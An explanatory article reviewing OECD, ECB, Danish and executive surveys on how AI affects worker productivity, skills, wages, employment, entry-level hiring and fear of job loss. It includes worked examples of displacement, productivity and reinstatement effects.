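In June 2026, 56% of euro-area workers who used AI told the European Central Bank that they completed more work with it, and 47% said the quality was better, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Eurozone workers see AI gains but fear job losses*. Users who got no more done most often blamed the time it took to check and correct what the AI produced. These percentages are lower than the OECD's from 2022, but "completed more work" is a narrower test than "improved my performance", so the difference does not mean that AI had become less useful. In a February 2026 Gallup survey of 23,717 US employees, 65% felt positive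 about AI's effect on productivity, according to Tom's Hardware's *Half of all US employees now use artificial intelligence at work*.

AI users still report gains that most executives do not see in their firms' productivity. The median user in the European Central Bank's survey saved three hours a week, as reported in Cyprus Mail's *AI saves workers three hours a week, according to the study* (2026). That is 8% of a 38-hour week. With 52% of workers using AI, the saving would be about 4% of all hours worked if the median were typical. Yet Yotzov and colleagues surveyed executives in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and Australia, and nine in ten reported that AI had no effect on their firm's productivity over the past three years. Some of the saved time may go into checking or into tasks that add little to output, and some users probably overestimate what they save. On average,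 the executives predict that AI will raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years.

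## What the surveys found on skills, wages and jobs

About half of the AI users in the 2022 wave said AI had made some of their skills less valuable (51% in finance and 45% in manufacturing). Over 80% of users said AI had improved their performance, so at least three in ten in finance and a quarter in manufacturing must have said both. The two answers can both be true of an inspector who finds hairline cracks by eye. Once a camera finds them for her, she will check more parts, but her skill at spotting them will be worth less to the factory.

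### How employers met new skill needs

Of the 743 AI adopters, 356 (48%) said AI had changed the skills they needed. About two-thirds of these firms trained their staff, fewer than half recruited, and fewer than one in five made staff redundant or did not replace people who left. These figures come from Capgemini. Among all adopters, about a third trained staff to meet new skill needs and fewer than a tenth reduced staff.

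"Training" could mean anything from a one-hour demonstration to a year-long course, so the figure doesn't show that workers learned enough to keep up. Some workers may also have received more training than others. *Artificial intelligence and jobs* (Green, 2023), Chapter 3 of the Outlook, cites OECD case studies in which low-skilled workers were often the hardest to retrain or move to other work when AI took over their tasks.

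The OECD expects less than 1% of workers to need advanced AI skills such as programming or developing models. Far more will need digital skills and the ability to interpret data. A loan officer, for instance, doesn't have to know how to train a credit-scoring model, but should notice when a score makes no sense for a customer.

### Wages

In finance, 42% of workers expected AI to lower wages within ten years and 16% expected it to raise them. In manufacturing the figures were 41% and 13%. The rest, more than four in ten in each sector, expected no change or had no view.

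These are forecasts, and economic theory allows for either outcome. If AI makes a job easier to learn, more people can do it and employers can pay less. If AI makes workers more productive and those workers are scarce, employers may pay more to keep them.

In *AI Adoption and Firm Size*, Bonin, Darougheh and Kuchler (2026) used monthly payroll records to follow Danish firms that first used AI in 2023, and found no effect on wages by late 2025. This evidence is early, and comparing adopters with other firms cannot detect a change that affects both. For example, if AI lowered the going rate for bookkeepers across the country, their pay would fall at firms with and without AI.

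### Three effects on employment

Most AI adopters in the 2022 wave said AI had not changed employment in their company. Slightly more reported a decrease than an increase, but the difference was not statistically significant. In a US Census Bureau survey covering 2016 to 2018, 26% of firms that had adopted AI said it had increased their employment, and under 10% reported a decrease.

Both surveys count firms rather than jobs. If ten firms each add two employees because of AI and an eleventh cuts 100, ten of the eleven report growth even though together they employ 80 fewer people.

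Green uses the example of a warehouse to explain why AI could raise or lower employment. Pickers walk to the shelves and collect the items in each order, and packers box them. The firm then installs an AI system that brings the shelves to the pickers.

- The **displacement effect** is the loss of work that AI takes over. The warehouse needs fewer pickers because they no longer walk.
- The **productivity effect** comes from lower costs. If the firm cuts its prices and orders rise, it needs more packers and forklift operators. Customers may also spend what they save on other things, which creates jobs elsewhere.
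- The **reinstatement effect** is the creation of new tasks. Someone has to monitor, maintain and improve the moving shelves.

Suppose the warehouse employs 60 pickers, 32 packers and eight forklift operators, and the system lets 40 pickers do the work of 60. Employment falls from 100 to 80. Orders would have to rise by 25% to bring employment back to 100, or by 20% if the warehouse also hired four technicians for the shelves.

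Whether orders rise that much depends on how far prices fall and how customers respond. If everyone earns the same and wages are half of the firm's costs, losing 20 pickers saves 10% of costs, before paying for the system and the technicians. Even if the firm passes on the whole saving, each 1% cut in price must bring in 2.5% more orders to restore the 20 jobs. If it keeps half the saving as profit, each 1% cut must bring in 5% more. Green also cites the economist James Bessen, who argues that the response fades over time because customers who already have most of what they want buy little more when prices fall again.

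### Why the early effects were small

The studies of total employment that Green reviews found no significant decrease due to AI. They mostly compared occupations, industries or local areas by how much their tasks overlapped with what AI could do. In the United States, neither Felten, Raj and Seamans nor Acemoglu and colleagues found an effect on total employment in data from the 2010s.

There were still signs of displacement. Acemoglu and colleagues also studied online job advertisements and found that the firms most exposed to AI advertised fewer jobs that did not require AI skills, while vacancies for people with AI skills grew. Grennan and Michaely found that equity analysts, who predict how shares will perform, were more likely to leave the profession if there was a lot of public data on the shares they covered, which makes the work easier for AI. Green concludes that the only two studies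 to separate the displacement effect from the productivity effect both found that displacement was larger.

Low adoption is one reason such losses did not show up in total employment. Only 3.2% of US firms used AI between 2016 and 2018. Even if those firms employed a tenth of all workers and each cut its staff by 5%, total employment would have fallen by just 0.5%. This explanation is much weaker for recent years, since a fifth of firms in OECD countries used AI by 2025.

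Firms also reduced their staff slowly. A Canadian car-parts maker in the case studies reported large productivity gains from AI software that cut custom metal moulds, but it reduced its workforce gradually, through planned retirements. Other firms kept people on in case the AI worked less well than they hoped. A manager at such a firm could have answered "no change" in early 2022 and "decreased" three years later, even if the technology had stayed the same.

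New work also offset some of the losses. Adopters need engineers and managers to reorganise production before they benefit from AI, so employment can stay steady or rise at first. Highly skilled workers, whose tasks overlapped most with AI, had gained jobs relative to others over the previous decade. Green cautions that generative AI could overturn these findings, a caution reflected in the chapter's subtitle, "No signs of slowing labour demand (yet)".

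### The 27% of jobs at high risk

Press coverage of the Outlook often reported the survey results alongside the finding that 27% of jobs were at high risk of automation. That figure comes from a study separate from the surveys, in which Lassébie and Quintini asked AI researchers to rate how easily technology could replicate 98 skills and abilities.

Lassébie and Quintini averaged the experts' ratings for each skill, then gave each occupation a score from 0 to 5, with more weight on the skills that matter most in that occupation. They classed the top quarter of occupations as those at highest risk. In 2019, these occupations accounted for 27% of employment on average across the OECD countries in the sample.

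Because the cut-off is relative, about a quarter of occupations would fall into the highest-risk group even if the experts had rated every skill as very hard to automate. If all occupations were the same size, that group would make up 25% of employment. The group's share of employment is more useful for comparing countries. It was highest in Hungary, the Slovak Republic and the Czech Republic, and lowest in Luxembourg, the United Kingdom and Sweden.

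The Next Web's *OECD* (2023), a news article on the Outlook, instead defines the group as jobs that rely on more than 25 of about 100 easily automated skills. That would be an absolute cut-off, which doesn't match the note under Green's chart.

The 27% figure is based on experts' assessments of robotics and other technologies as well as AI, and the occupations with the highest scores include construction, farming and fishing. Managers' work overlaps heavily with what AI can do, but they are among those at lowest risk because their jobs also require many skills that machines lack.

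### Employers in 2026

The first results of the 2026 wave do not point to widespread job losses from AI either, according to the OECD brief of 1 December. Few firms said AI had played a major role in reducing their headcount. Kommersant gives the figures:

| Result | Who gave it | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Headcount grew in the past year | AI adopters | 39% |
| Headcount fell in the past year | AI adopters | 11% |
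| Headcount fell in the past year | Other firms | 12% |
| AI will not affect headcount in the coming year | AI adopters | 71% |
| Beginners were hit harder than experienced staff | Firms that linked cuts to AI | 47% |
| I know of AI-related cuts at my employer | Workers | 8% |
| I seriously fear losing my job to AI within a year | Workers | 16% |

AI may have made a difference even though similar shares of adopters (11%) and other firms (12%) shrank. Firms that use AI tend to be larger and more productive, so they would probably have done better than other firms even without it. If, for example, only 6% of adopters would have shrunk without AI, then AI would have nearly doubled that share, and the survey would still show 11% against 12%. The 39% that grew doesn't show that AI caused growth either, since a firm may buy AI because it is growing.

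Green had already treated such comparisons as weaker evidence than studies of exposure. Firms often introduce AI along with other technologies, and workers who hear about a new system may leave whether or not it threatens their jobs.

Bonin and colleagues estimate the effect of AI more closely by comparing each Danish firm's employment with its own existing trend. By late 2025, employment at firms that had adopted AI in 2023 had fallen 11% further below trend than at non-adopters. The gap came from reduced hiring rather than layoffs, and only from adopters with fewer than 100 full-time staff. In occupations exposed to AI, employment was 25% below trend, compared with 7% in others.

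This result is compatible with the OECD's. Suppose a firm was on course to grow from 50 to 60 employees but ended up 11% lower, at about 53. Its manager would truthfully tell the OECD that headcount had grown, and might not think AI had eliminated any jobs. The Danish method is not an experiment, though, and some firms may have adopted AI when they expected trouble. The adopters that shrank also employed too few people to affect employment in Denmark as a whole.

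The two sources seem to disagree about firm size. The OECD finds that AI poses a larger risk to employees of large firms, while in Denmark the whole effect came from smaller firms. Part of the explanation may be that a company with 5,000 employees is more likely than one with 20 to have cut at least one job because of AI, even if the risk to each employee is the same. The OECD surveys also did not cover Denmark.

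### Fewer openings for beginners

Among the firms that had cut staff because of AI, 38% only froze hiring, 28% only laid people off and 31% did both. In total, 69% froze hiring and 59% laid people off.

Since few firms blamed AI for cuts, these percentages may be based on few answers. If there were 100 such firms, the margin of error on the 47% that said beginners were hit harder would be about ten points, and the gap between freezes and layoffs could easily be due to chance.

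Evidence from France and Germany makes the finding about beginners more credible. In France, permanent hires of young people have fallen more since late 2022 in the occupations where generative AI can do or assist with the most tasks, according to Banque de France's *Generative AI*. Fewer contracts have ended too, and total employment does not differ significantly between firms that use AI intensively and other firms. ifo Institut's *Frühindikator zeigt starke Wirkung von KI auf Berufschancen von Einsteigern* (2026) describes a similar pattern in Germany, where employment is falling among young entrants to occupations highly exposed to AI but is stable overall.

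These comparisons may reflect something other than AI, since a slump in software or consulting would also hit young people in exposed occupations hardest. But they do not depend on managers' opinions about the cause, so their agreement with the OECD survey gives its findings some support.

A hiring freeze is also hard to see from inside a company, because nobody loses a job and the graduates who would have been hired are not there to answer a worker survey. The average unemployment rate may not show it either. Vazquez (2026), in *IA aún no desplaza masivamente a los trabajadores*, reports, citing the 2026 Employment Outlook, that the OECD unemployment rate was 4.9%, just above its record low of 4.8%. People looking for a first job are such a small part of the labour force that their prospects could worsen considerably without changing this rate much.

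### What executives expect

*Firm Data on AI*, by Yotzov and colleagues, found much the same as the OECD about the recent past. Nine in ten of the nearly 6,000 executives surveyed said AI had not affected employment at their firms over the previous three years.

On average, the executives expect AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years but output by only 0.8%. Firms would then need fewer workers, and the executives expect AI to reduce employment by 0.7%.

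The average fall in headcount of 0.7% forecast in the survey by Yotzov and colleagues can be compatible with the OECD's finding that 71% of adopters expect no effect. The OECD asked about one year and counted firms, whereas Yotzov and colleagues asked about three years and averaged the size of the change. If 71% of firms expect no change and the other 29% expect to shrink by 2.4% on average, the overall average is a fall of 0.7%. For a company with 1,000 employees, that is seven jobs over three years, which it could cut without dismissing anyone.

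Employees were more optimistic than executives and expected AI to raise employment at their firms by 0.5% over the same period. They may still have worried about their own jobs, since a bank clerk, for example, could expect the bank to hire more programmers than it loses clerks.

### How worried workers are

The 2022 wave produced two correct but very different figures on fear of job loss. The Next Web's headline was that 60% of finance and manufacturing workers "fear AI replacement", while about 20% were very or extremely worried about losing their job to AI within ten years.

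The two figures differ because the first includes everyone who reported some worry, while the second includes only those who chose the strongest answers. Out of every 100 workers, about 20 were very or extremely worried, 40 were less worried, and 40 reported no worry. A journalist could therefore report either about 20% or about 60% from the same answers. Neither figure is the share of workers who thought they would lose their job.

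In 2026, 16% of workers seriously feared losing their job to AI within the next year, twice as many as knew of AI-related cuts at their employer. Young workers and those without secondary education were more likely to fear this. The drop from the earlier 20% doesn't show that workers had become calmer, because the questions covered different periods, and the surveys covered different countries and sectors. For example, a worker with a 2% chance of losing her job to AI each year has an 18% chance of losing it over ten years (1 − 0.98¹⁰), so she could reasonably worry about the next decade while feeling calm about the next year.

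The newer figure may point to more fear. Anyone who seriously fears losing a job within a year presumably also fears losing it within ten. If the OECD had repeated the ten-year question in 2026, at least 16% would probably have given a worried answer, and more if some workers felt safe for the next year but not for the whole decade.
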